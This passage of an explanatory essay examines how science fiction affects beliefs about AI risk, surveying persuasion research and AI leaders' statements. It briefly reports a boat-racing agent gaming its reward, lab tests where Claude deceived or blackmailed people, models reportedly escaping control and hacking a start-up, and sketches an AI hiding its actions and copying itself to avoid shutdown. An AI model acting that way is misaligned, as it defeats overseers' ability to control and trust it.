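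Knowing that *The Terminator* is fiction may therefore do less than one would expect to keep it from changing a viewer's beliefs. But "Murder at the Mall" was based on a true account and describes events that a newspaper could have reported, whereas a story about a killer robot from the future is much harder to mistake for news.

### Facts picked up along the way

Readers can absorb factual claims from a story even if they don't believe its plot. In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories that contained information about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. They used information from the stories in their answers, even when it was wrong. Similarly, someone reading a thriller could come to believe from a line of dialogue that certain computers can rewrite their own programs, without believing anything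 else in the book.

Knowing the correct fact only partly protects readers from errors in a story. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) describes the effect as robust even when the error contradicts a well-known fact. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to prevent it in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning students that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did making the stories easier to read. Making students check for errors after every sentence reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013) on the blog OnFiction, readers repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed, so spotting a mistake nearly always protected them from it.

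Readers also forget where they learned things. They can usually say which facts came from a story soon after finishing it, but they are worse at this a week later. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, reasoned that a story might therefore become more persuasive as time passes. Readers at first discount a claim because they remember it came from fiction, but later they remember the claim and forget its source. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect.

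In an experiment in Cologne, most of the 81 participants read a 19-page story about a fake kidnapping, and the rest read an unrelated story. Characters in the kidnapping story made claims about the real world, half of them false (for example, that exercise weakens the heart and lungs). On a nine-point scale, the false claims reduced belief in the truth by 0.34 points among people who answered immediately, and by 0.61 points among others who answered two weeks later.

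The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than these averages suggest. The increase of 0.27 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Appel and Richter's test found a significant change, but it compared false claims with true ones, and agreement with the true ones rose slightly over the same two weeks. They also say they cannot be sure that readers at first discounted the story because it was fiction and later forgot to do so. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a review of later work, argues that keeping track of sources cannot by itself explain how memory separates fact from fiction.

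### How big the effect is and how long it lasts

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an irrelevant one, a story moved people's beliefs towards its message by 0.32 standard deviations on average, though an average anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55 would fit the data. An earlier analysis, Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, covered 37 experiments on beliefs and found a correlation of 0.17, which is an effect of about the same size. It found mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

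If people's estimates of the chance of a machine catastrophe have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average effect would raise a viewer's estimate by just under five points, for example from 10% to almost 15%. A film could shift many people's estimates by that much without convincing any engineer who was calm about the risk that catastrophe is likely.

Even this may be too high for ordinary life. Across all the outcomes that Rahmani and colleagues studied, the average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, and the field result was compatible with no effect. Most of the experiments also concerned health or prejudice, where the story is often meant to teach a lesson. People who write thrillers about murderous computers usually aren't trying to teach readers how likely that danger is.

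The evidence on duration mostly goes against Appel and Richter. The effect declined in almost every study that Rahmani and colleagues found with both early and late measurements, although some effects lasted more than a year. Green and Appel (2024) write in a review of research on absorption that stories change people "at least temporarily".

Stories are also not clearly better than plain information at changing what people think is true. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 experiments that compared the two. Stories changed attitudes (whether people are for or against something) more than information did, but the two did not differ in their effect on beliefs, immediately or later. In health campaigns, according to *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, statistics changed beliefs more than stories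 did.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch or read them. This seems very plausible for science fiction, since a twelve-year-old who would never open a report on computer safety may read five novels about computers in a summer.

### Examples that come easily to mind

A story might also raise a reader's estimate of a danger without teaching any facts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people heard a list of names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who compared the numbers, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was in the majority.

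Vivid cases can have a similar effect on judgements of danger. Appel and Richter describe a 1994 study in which Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people either accurate figures about the consequences of carjackings or descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions distorted people's beliefs about carjackings, and the distortion was greater after a week than immediately.

A person thinking about carjackings can remember real ones, but until a few years ago, almost the only examples of machines escaping control that came readily to mind were fictional. If people judge the likelihood of such an escape, too, by how easily they can recall examples, HAL and Skynet could make it seem more likely, even to someone who would never cite a film as a reason.

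The same habit can make people underestimate a danger that is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students who struggled to imagine having a disease with vague symptoms judged themselves less likely to catch it. Someone who grew up watching *The Terminator* might therefore worry too much about robot soldiers and too little about the future that alarmed Bill Joy, in which people gradually hand decisions to machines until they can no longer switch them off.

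### Why a detailed story seems likely

A good novelist makes each event follow naturally from the one before. This makes the story more convincing, but each added event can only lower the probability of the whole sequence or leave it unchanged. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman found that adding an event to a scenario can lead professionals to rate it as more probable. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that, in that year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. Both events together can't be more probable than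 the suspension alone, because the suspension occurs whenever both do. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two averages cannot both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment which was wrong. The invasion gave one group a reason for a diplomatic break that the other group may not have thought of. That other group's average of 0.14% could have been too low, in which case the extra detail corrected an oversight.

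A novel about a dangerous machine might have five steps. A company builds a program that can do research, the program gets access to its own code, it hides what it is doing, it copies itself to other computers, and nobody manages to shut down the copies. If each step is 70% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of the first two together is 49%, and the chance of all five is about 17%. A reader who found each step likely could easily finish the book thinking the chance of the whole story was much closer to 70%.

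A particular story can be very unlikely even when the kind of harm it describes is not. Suppose there are ten independent ways in which machines could cause a disaster, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one. A reader could correctly judge the plots of ten novels to be very unlikely and still be wrong to conclude that nothing of the sort will happen.

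That calculation depends heavily on the disasters being independent. Suppose instead that all ten require the same breakthrough, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that each disaster would have a 50% chance if the breakthrough happened. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now just under 10%. Someone who reads ten novels can't learn from them whether the disasters they describe depend on the same breakthrough, or therefore whether 10% or 40% is nearer the truth.

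### Science fiction and killer robots

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, 2018) describes an experiment that was part of the American survey linking science fiction to opposition to autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time.

Young and Carpenter prompted some people to think about science fiction before asking them about autonomous weapons. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons was stronger in that group.

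The prompt seems to have made people who had already seen a lot of science fiction rely on it more, even though it didn't show anyone a new film. This fits the research on ease of recall. The experiment can't show whether the viewing or the opposition came first. A person might also want to ban killer robots simply because it seems wrong to let a machine decide who dies, without expecting the robots to escape control.

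### From students to experts

A gripping story may easily change an undergraduate's guess about how often people stab each other in Ohio shopping centres, because the undergraduate has very little else to go on. An AI researcher who has spent ten years watching programs fail has much more evidence for rejecting or accepting what a film suggests about machines.

Knowing about a subject doesn't always make people resist a story's claims. For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Melanie Green had 152 undergraduates read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. Readers who already knew something about the subject were more absorbed, and the story persuaded both them and the other readers. But knowledge of fraternities mainly helps a reader picture the scene, while knowing how computers work could just as well ruin a film by making its mistakes obvious. Noticing a mistake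 usually keeps a person from learning it as fact.

Most of the forecasters in Istanbul made predictions for a living, and a plausible cause still appears to have affected their estimates. This is a reason not to assume that professionals think differently, though presumably few of them had spent years studying the chance of a break in diplomatic relations.

Motives can matter as much as knowledge. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) compare how members of the American public and state legislators responded to the same story about a Denver couple struggling to find childcare. Compared with a plain argument for the same policies, the story increased support among members of the public who initially opposed them. Among legislators, it reduced willingness to promote the policies, apparently because of Republicans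 who already opposed them. In both groups, the story provoked more counterarguments than the plain argument, the opposite of what Green and Brock's theory predicts.

People who run AI companies have positions to defend, as legislators do. An executive who expects regulation to hurt the business might dispute a frightening film's claims, while a colleague who already wants regulation might accept its mistakes. But the childcare story openly promoted a policy, so it may have put people on their guard in a way that a novel wouldn't.

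In Field's experiment, the closest recent one to this question, short readings about AI risk had no clear effect on machine learning experts. But with only about 22 people per text, a simple comparison of two groups would fail more than four times out of five to detect an effect as large as the average Rahmani and colleagues found for beliefs.

Many of the technologists who credit science fiction read it long before they were experts. At thirteen they were ordinary readers, so experiments on students may describe them at that age better than experiments on professionals would. But the effect would have to last for decades. The longest follow-up in Rahmani and colleagues' collection was two years, and effects usually shrank well before that. If a novel still affects what an engineer believes at forty-five, something has probably reinforced its influence, such as rereading it (as Hans Moravec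 did), talking about it with colleagues, or doing work that kept bringing it to mind.

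## What today's AI leaders say they took from science fiction

Five of the best-known people in AI are building it and have warned that it could be extremely dangerous. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI, Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Sam Altman heads OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark are co-founders of Anthropic. All five have referred to science fiction in public statements. Like most of the evidence on this subject, these statements are self-reports. Their audiences usually include investors, customers or regulators, and Musk's have also included a jury.

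### Musk's two outcomes

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its mission as a nonprofit. On 28 April 2026 he told a jury in Oakland, California, that AI "could kill us all". According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026), he said that "we don't want to have a Terminator outcome" and that he would prefer "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like Star Trek", the series Roddenberry created.

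Musk has cited *The Terminator* to describe what he fears and *Star Trek* to describe what he hopes for, but he traced his reason for helping to found OpenAI to a conversation. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that his concerns crystallised in 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. He says Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future, and that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

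Musk's worry didn't start with Page. In June 2014 he mentioned *The Terminator* on the business channel CNBC while explaining why he had invested in AI companies. That August he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's nonfiction book about the dangers of AI. The film may have frightened him years earlier, or he may have mentioned it only because television viewers and jurors know it.

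He has also used the film to argue for his own companies. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," which would avoid a "Terminator future situation". OpenAI's lead lawyer told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle and now ran a competing company. The judge later barred further discussion of existential risk from AI. On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not rule on their merits. We therefore can't tell from the verdict whose account of his motives was more accurate.

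### Banks's Culture and its readers

Musk's more detailed hopes resemble Iain M. Banks's Culture novels more than *Star Trek*. In an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, he predicted that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said work would become optional, like growing vegetables when you could buy them in a shop, and money would be meaningless within ten years because robots would make more than people could consume. In Banks's novels, citizens of the Culture live without money or any need to work, under the care of machines called Minds.

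Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, writes that Musk explicitly acknowledged in the interview that his ideas about AI's impact came straight from Banks, but none of the remarks Ferguson quotes mentions the novelist. A post by Musk that appears in Diário de Notícias' *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'* is better evidence. In it, Musk says AI and robots would let everyone who wanted a penthouse have one, and tells people to read the Culture books for a better idea of this future. Recommending the books is not quite the same as getting a forecast from them, but the magazine Nautilus also quotes him calling himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and SpaceX named three landing platforms after Banks's spaceships. Musk would probably picture abundance somewhat differently if he had never read the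 books.

The novels also supplied an idea that Musk connects with danger. Diário de Notícias reports that he has said people will need to merge with technology to avoid becoming the AIs' pets, and that he has referred to the "neural lace", a brain implant in Banks's books. In court he described the goal of Neuralink, his brain-chip company, as AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". Because the term "neural lace" comes from Banks, it is fairly good evidence that the novels influenced Musk. It is not evidence that they also gave him the fear, since most of Banks's humans are quite content to let the Minds look after them.

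On *The Ezra Klein Show* in 2023, Hassabis recommended Banks's *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel. He said the book had been formative for him and that he had read it while working on the video game *Theme Park*. He still considered it the best depiction of an optimistic future after artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly anything a human mind can. *Theme Park* came out in 1994, when Hassabis was 17, and he had been programming since childhood, so Banks probably didn't give him his interest in computers, but may have given him a picture of where AI could lead.

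Hassabis and Musk also emphasise different parts of that picture. Musk talks about penthouses, while Hassabis spoke of travelling to the stars and of humanity flourishing. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, Gray (2026) writes that Hassabis aims to understand the universe and use that knowledge for human benefit, and thinks he has little interest in money or power for their own sake.

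Amodei took a political lesson from the same novelist. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about how well powerful AI could turn out, discusses Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through an elaborate game. Players' strategies reflect their values, and he beats the emperor by playing in a way that reflects the Culture's. Amodei uses this to illustrate his hope that values such as fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run, though the novel isn't evidence for that because Banks chose the winner.

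Other readers find the Culture much less helpful to its admirers. Nautilus points out that Banks's utopia has banished billionaires and their influence to the most backward parts of the galaxy. Ferguson thinks two of its assumptions are very unlikely: that AI will produce limitless abundance and that its priorities will match people's. A reader who notices the second assumption could finish a Culture novel more worried than before, since everything good in that society depends on the Minds being kind.

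### Altman and *Her*

In May 2024, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent spoken conversation, Altman posted the single word "her". He meant Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI with a warm female voice. The man later learns that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them. At the end she and the other AIs leave humanity behind.

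Altman had said in 2023 that he admired how well the film predicted how people would interact with AI. He seems to have taken from it an idea for an interface, or at least for advertising one. This is close to what the network specialist in Dillon's interviews took from *Neuromancer*. The reference soon embarrassed OpenAI, because Scarlett Johansson, who voiced Samantha, complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. OpenAI said it had not imitated her, but stopped using the voice.

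Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that technologists who treat *Her* as something to aspire to have misread it. Perhaps they have, but Samantha is delightful company for most of the film, and Altman could have understood the sad ending and still wanted to sell people a voice like hers.

Altman's fear has a different source, or at least he presents it differently. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He added that it need not be the "inherently evil sci-fi version" to kill everyone, because it could just not care about people and use the resources they need for some other goal. The post also recommended Bostrom's book.

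He has also given a cheerful meaning to "Singularity", Vernor Vinge's word for the end of the human era. He called a 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, and Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) reports him as saying that the future in which AI has surpassed humanity is already here. Eliezer Yudkowsky learned about the Singularity from Vinge's commentary and came to expect it to be deadly, so the word itself can't explain why the two men differ.

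### Stories that Amodei and Clark tell

Amodei's essay about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. When a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would put to an alien civilisation, she says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. The scene allows for some hope, because these aliens did survive.

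Amodei took his title and a way to introduce his subject from the film, but probably not his fears. Most of the essay is about particular dangers that are not in the scene, such as AI systems that turn against their makers, terrorists who get help with biological weapons, and governments that use AI to seize power. Amodei has also tried to distance himself from science fiction. In 2024 he complained that people who discuss radical futures often adopt a science fiction tone, which makes others take them less seriously.

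Amodei does think that fiction could make AI more dangerous in another way. AI models learn from huge amounts of text, including many stories about machines that rebel, and he suggests that a model might come to expect itself to rebel. This could happen even if the stories didn't change any engineer's mind. Finn makes a similar argument and says that Anthropic has begun training some models on stories in which AI assistants give good advice in ethically difficult situations.

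Clark writes fiction himself. His newsletter, *Import AI*, summarises new research and usually ends with one of his short stories, followed by a list of things that inspired it. The lists often include technical developments, so at least some of the influence runs from research to fiction. Clark uses the stories to imagine what a result might lead to, much as Vinge did with his. Vinge also thought that writing fiction had changed what he expected, and writing stories regularly for years could have done the same to Clark.

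In a speech in October 2025, Clark compared people facing AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. He said that the child turns on the light and sees a pile of clothes, but people who turn on the light now see real creatures. He also gave a reason for his fear that came from an experiment.

### Reasons from outside fiction

In 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its training rewarded it for scoring points, which it earned by hitting targets along the course, and not for finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. Clark told this story again in his 2025 speech because he thinks the same problem remains. In his January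 2026 essay, Amodei also describes laboratory tests in which Anthropic's model, Claude, deceived or blackmailed people in invented situations.

Musk and Hassabis also worry about what current models can do. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, a reprint of the *Economist* article, reports that Hassabis proposed an industry body to test models for dangers. Musk wanted to extend the effort to China and give leading laboratories a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. He said the models were improving rapidly and that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. According to MyJoyOnline, the interview took place the day before OpenAI revealed that it had lost control of some of its most advanced models during a security test and that they had hacked a start-up.

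These reasons could still be incomplete. Someone who found HAL frightening at twelve may now cite the boat experiment because it sounds more respectable. But others can repeat the experiment and check whether a similar system behaves the same way.

### Lepore's charge of bad reading

Jill Lepore argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026) that tech leaders misread their favourite stories. The book is about what she calls "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". Szalai, in *Rule by automation*, quotes her accusing Silicon Valley's billionaires of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals".

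Lepore's most detailed example is Musk's reading of Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which Musk has called the book that influenced him most. In the novel, a giant computer spends seven and a half million years working out that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Lepore reads the book as an attack on imperialism, the very rich and unregulated capitalism. According to The Indian Express' *The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State*, she suggests that Musk missed its anti-apartheid subtext and took away only a lesson about asking the right question.

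The lesson Musk took from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* is also in the book, since the joke about 42 depends on it. Lepore makes a good case that Musk read Adams narrowly, but that doesn't show that a fuller reading would have changed what he built. Szalai raises the simplest alternative explanation, that Musk doesn't care what Adams thought of rich people.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Lepore tells the journalist Chris Hedges that she relies on the writings, speeches and interviews of men such as Musk, Altman and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who talk fondly about the books of their boyhood. She says they would read H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, an anti-imperialist novel about invaders from Mars, as a manual for conquering other planets. She is giving her impression of their attitude rather than quoting any of them. An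 engineer can also take a warning from Wells, as Leo Szilard read a different Wells novel as a young man and tried to keep the chain reaction secret.

These men's fond memories show that they enjoyed science fiction, but not that it caused their beliefs. The novelist N. K. Jemisin told Nautilus that she didn't think any science fiction had influenced Musk, Jeff Bezos or Mark Zuckerberg, and that they claim it did because "it makes them seem smart". She offers no evidence for this either, but someone could publicly claim to have read Banks whether or not he had influenced them.

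Penguin makes the strongest version of the charge in its description of Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which says that the people she writes about "drew their ideas not from science, but from science fiction". But Lepore told Hedges that government by machine emerged largely by accident over two centuries, and she traces some of Musk's ideas to the technocracy movement of the 1930s. Technocrats wanted scientists and engineers to run society without elections, money or banks, and to provide everyone with something like a basic income. Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, led the movement in Canada.

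Musk's prediction that money will become meaningless therefore resembles both Banks's Culture and his grandfather's politics. We can't tell from the resemblance alone which mattered more. Musk recommends Banks, while Haldeman died when Musk was two, so any influence from him would have had to come through the family or other people's writing. Musk may instead have reasoned that very cheap robots would make goods very cheap, a conclusion he has reason to like because he sells robots.

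Lepore suggests in Kane's interview that these men have never read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. But Reo Eveleth, a reporter who writes about the future, called it naive to think that the right stories would show them they are wrong, in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025). The podcast's co-host Alex Hanna added that someone who reads Butler badly could take her books as encouragement to travel to the stars. Eveleth suspects that these men were influenced more by stories in which clever, bullied boys end up in charge.

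Cory Doctorow's experience is good evidence that some readers miss a novelist's warning. He told Nautilus that his first novel is about how horrific an economy based on reputation would be, and that many people have written to say they were excited and planned to build its technology. Unlike a founder's general fondness for Asimov, these plans involved a specific idea from one book. Doctorow doesn't say whether any of these readers built it.

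### Did founders build what the stories warned against?

The novelist Charles Stross makes a similar criticism in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, where he blames the future we face on "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". His examples include Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Bezos's preference for giant habitats in orbit, and the $10 billion Zuckerberg spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world.

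Zuckerberg's metaverse fits best, because its name comes from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, a novel set in a grim future America. But Facebook also had a commercial reason to build its own platform, since most of its users reached it on phones whose software Apple and Google controlled.

Bezos's space habitats are a much weaker example of science fiction's influence. Stross himself traces them to plans from the 1970s. The best-known were by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who presented them as serious engineering. Bezos was already talking about colonies in orbit when he finished high school in 1982, five years before the first of Banks's Culture novels, although Diário de Notícias says that Banks influenced his vision of life in space.

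Stross's explanation is weaker still for the leaders of AI companies. Musk, Hassabis and Amodei praise the Culture and *Star Trek*, which mostly portray intelligent machines as good companions and don't warn against building them. Musk understood that *The Terminator* is a warning, so misreading it can't explain why he owned a company that was building AI when he told a jury that AI could kill everyone.

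Writers may also bear some of the responsibility. Stross told Nautilus that he regrets not emphasising in his novel *Accelerando* how terrible the singularity turns out to be for humanity. Enthusiastic readers who missed the danger may therefore not have read the book badly.

### Chiang and the ruthless company

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, thinks the fear reflects the people who have it. Lepore summarizes his argument in her interview with Kane. Bostrom imagined a machine that, when told to make as many paper clips as possible, kills everyone because they are in the way and contain useful minerals. Chiang argues that companies already pursue a goal this single-mindedly and without pity, and will destroy a wetland or cut down a forest if it pays. On this view, there is no particular reason to expect real machines to behave like this unless the people who run such companies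 program them to.

The comparison describes some companies well, but it isn't evidence of where the fear came from. If running a ruthless business made people imagine ruthless machines, we would expect the fear to be rarer among people who had never run one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good both described the danger long before Silicon Valley's software companies existed. Chiang could reply that they had seen plenty of ruthless companies too. Testing his explanation properly would require comparing executives with researchers who have the same technical knowledge.

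The boat in the lagoon is a stronger objection to the claim that only corporate programming would make machines ruthless. Nobody wanted it to crash into other boats for points. The designers used the score as a convenient substitute for winning the race, and the system found a way to score points without winning. A company that harms people to raise its share price has a rather similar problem, even though it employs thousands of people who could object. Chiang's comparison may therefore be a reason to worry about both companies and machines.

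Chiang's argument works better as an account of what AI companies do. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's founders realised by 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough to build advanced AI, and began to discuss a for-profit structure. Musk, who had given at least $38 million, wanted to be chief executive with majority control. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the only thing Musk and Altman clearly agreed on at the trial was that AI would take enormous amounts of money.

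Competition also explains why people who fear a technology hurry to build it. Musk says he helped start OpenAI to keep AI out of the wrong hands, and he was especially worried about Google. Anyone who believes a careless rival will build a dangerous machine anyway has a reason to build it first, and investors will pay for the attempt. Musk told *The Economist* that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". The magazine observed that this choice conveniently serves his interests.

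Altman likes *Her*, Musk likes Adams and Banks, and Amodei quotes Banks and *Contact*, but all three have founded companies that raise billions of dollars to build the most capable models they can. This suggests that the cost of computing and pressure from rivals influence their conduct more than the particular stories do. Science fiction as a whole may still have influenced them, since all three know the genre and nobody has compared them with founders who never cared for it.

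## Whether fiction is a useful guide to technological risk

Elon Musk may have got his picture of a world without money from Iain M. Banks, but we can't infer from that whether Banks is a good writer to learn from. Some novelists and scholars think stories can prepare people for dangers nobody has yet seen, but several of the people most worried about AI think stories mostly mislead us about it.

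### Exploring a danger before it exists

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires. No such records exist for machines more intelligent than people, and waiting for them would be a mistake if the first accident is bad enough. Anyone who wants to think about the danger beforehand has to imagine it, which novelists have a lot of practice doing. I. J. Good's advice to take science fiction seriously now and then therefore makes sense.

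Dillon, who wrote *Storylistening* with Claire Craig about narrative evidence in public reasoning, calls works of literature "anticipatory narrative models of possible futures". A model starts from assumptions and follows their consequences. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", for instance, the robots' constant interference follows from their rule to guard people from harm. A reader who doubts the ending can look for the weak assumption, since the makers might have added a second rule or kept a way to switch the robots off. This exercise is useful even if nobody expects those particular robots to exist.

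The assumptions in a story are harder to inspect than those in a computer simulation. A simulation won't run until someone has typed in every assumption, but a novelist can have a guard fall asleep at the right moment, and few readers will notice that the plot depends on it.

A novel can also show how a machine affects people outside the laboratory. An engineer may know how safely a care robot lifts a patient, and an economist what it costs, but a novelist has to decide what the patient's daughter does when the robot refuses to let her father have a drink. Cory Doctorow told *Nautilus* that the great thing about cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that includes *Neuromancer*, was that it questioned who a gadget "does it for and who it does it to".

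N. K. Jemisin said that many old science fiction books accurately predicted certain technologies but missed "how we'd apply them, how we'd break them, how they'd break us". She makes an exception for writers who understood how societies work, such as Octavia Butler. If she is right, most science fiction has been weakest at predicting how people and technology affect each other, which is where it ought to have an advantage over engineering.

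The novelist David Brin told Nautilus that, according to retired military officers, works such as *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe* and *On the Beach* provoked changes and helped prevent accidental war. A story that led an air force to install better safeguards would later look like a failed prediction, so judging stories by whether their predictions came true undervalues successful warnings. But Brin's evidence is second-hand, and anyone whose prediction fails can claim that it worked as a warning. To believe the claim in a particular case, we would need records of what the officers changed and why.

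### Fictional evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response he hears is a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that this is a mistake, even though nobody thinks the films are true. Someone who hears "suppose we build a very smart AI" and answers that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* is using fictional evidence, which means treating an invented event as if somebody had observed it.

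Yudkowsky admits to doing this himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where the most technologically advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character.

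He allows that Vinge's portrayal of Tunç may reflect what Vinge expected, so it deserves some weight as the opinion of a man who taught computer science. It may also reflect only what the plot needed. Vinge's 1993 lecture is a much better source for his opinions, because there he says outright what he thinks will happen and roughly when.

Yudkowsky also objects that stories don't contain probabilities. He imagines a hero boarding an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45%). Nobody would read a novel written like this, so an author has to choose one weapon and one future, even without knowing what would happen.

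Yudkowsky's most interesting argument is that forecasters need most of their evidence just to identify which futures are worth considering. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures, and in one of them machines keep people in capsules. Evidence that rules out half of the remaining futures is worth one bit, so it takes ten bits to single out one future. After eight bits, four futures are left. If the capsule future is among them, it has a 25% chance, and two more bits would determine whether it will happen. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* lacks the eight bits of evidence that would justify asking about capsules rather than the other 1,023 possibilities. Yudkowsky's own example is a 100-bit proposition for which the first 98 bits of evidence are missing.

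One defense of fiction is that storytellers don't choose futures at random. Stanley Kubrick consulted I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky before he filmed HAL, so he based his choice partly on what computer scientists expected. But he also chose what would make a good film, and the audience can't tell which features of HAL came from the scientists and which from the needs of the plot.

Fiction can also limit which possibilities people consider. Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and it may well resemble neither. Thinking of *The Matrix* leads people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, instead of how many different kinds of artificial mind there could be or whether the outcome depends on how people build the first one. Yudkowsky thinks the worst harm is that remembered stories stop people from using their own imaginations.

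Many of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed fell back on films to describe a terrible future, though they might have had nothing better to say without them. Yudkowsky asks how much "havoc" two hours of moving pictures can wreak, but he probably overestimates what a single film can do to someone's judgement. The experiments that Rahmani and colleagues combined suggest that the average effect on beliefs is modest.

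### Good-story bias

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they seem more familiar. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. He suggests that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with no other civilisation taking its place. He says this may be much more likely than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but would be less entertaining to watch.

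Bostrom thinks that correcting for this bias would shift probability from exciting disasters to boring ones, and might increase the total. Suppose a person gives a 6% chance to a long war with robots and a 1% chance to a sudden catastrophe that kills everyone before they can fight back. After the correction, they might change these to 3% and 6%. They would be less worried about robot armies but more worried overall, since the total chance of disaster would have risen from 7% to 9%.

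Despite the bias, an exciting danger can be more likely than a boring one. Bostrom thought an accident with self-copying nanomachines was a smaller concern than a deliberate release, even though a deliberate release makes a better thriller. He reasoned that careful designers could prevent accidents, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild, but a murderer would leave out the safeguards.

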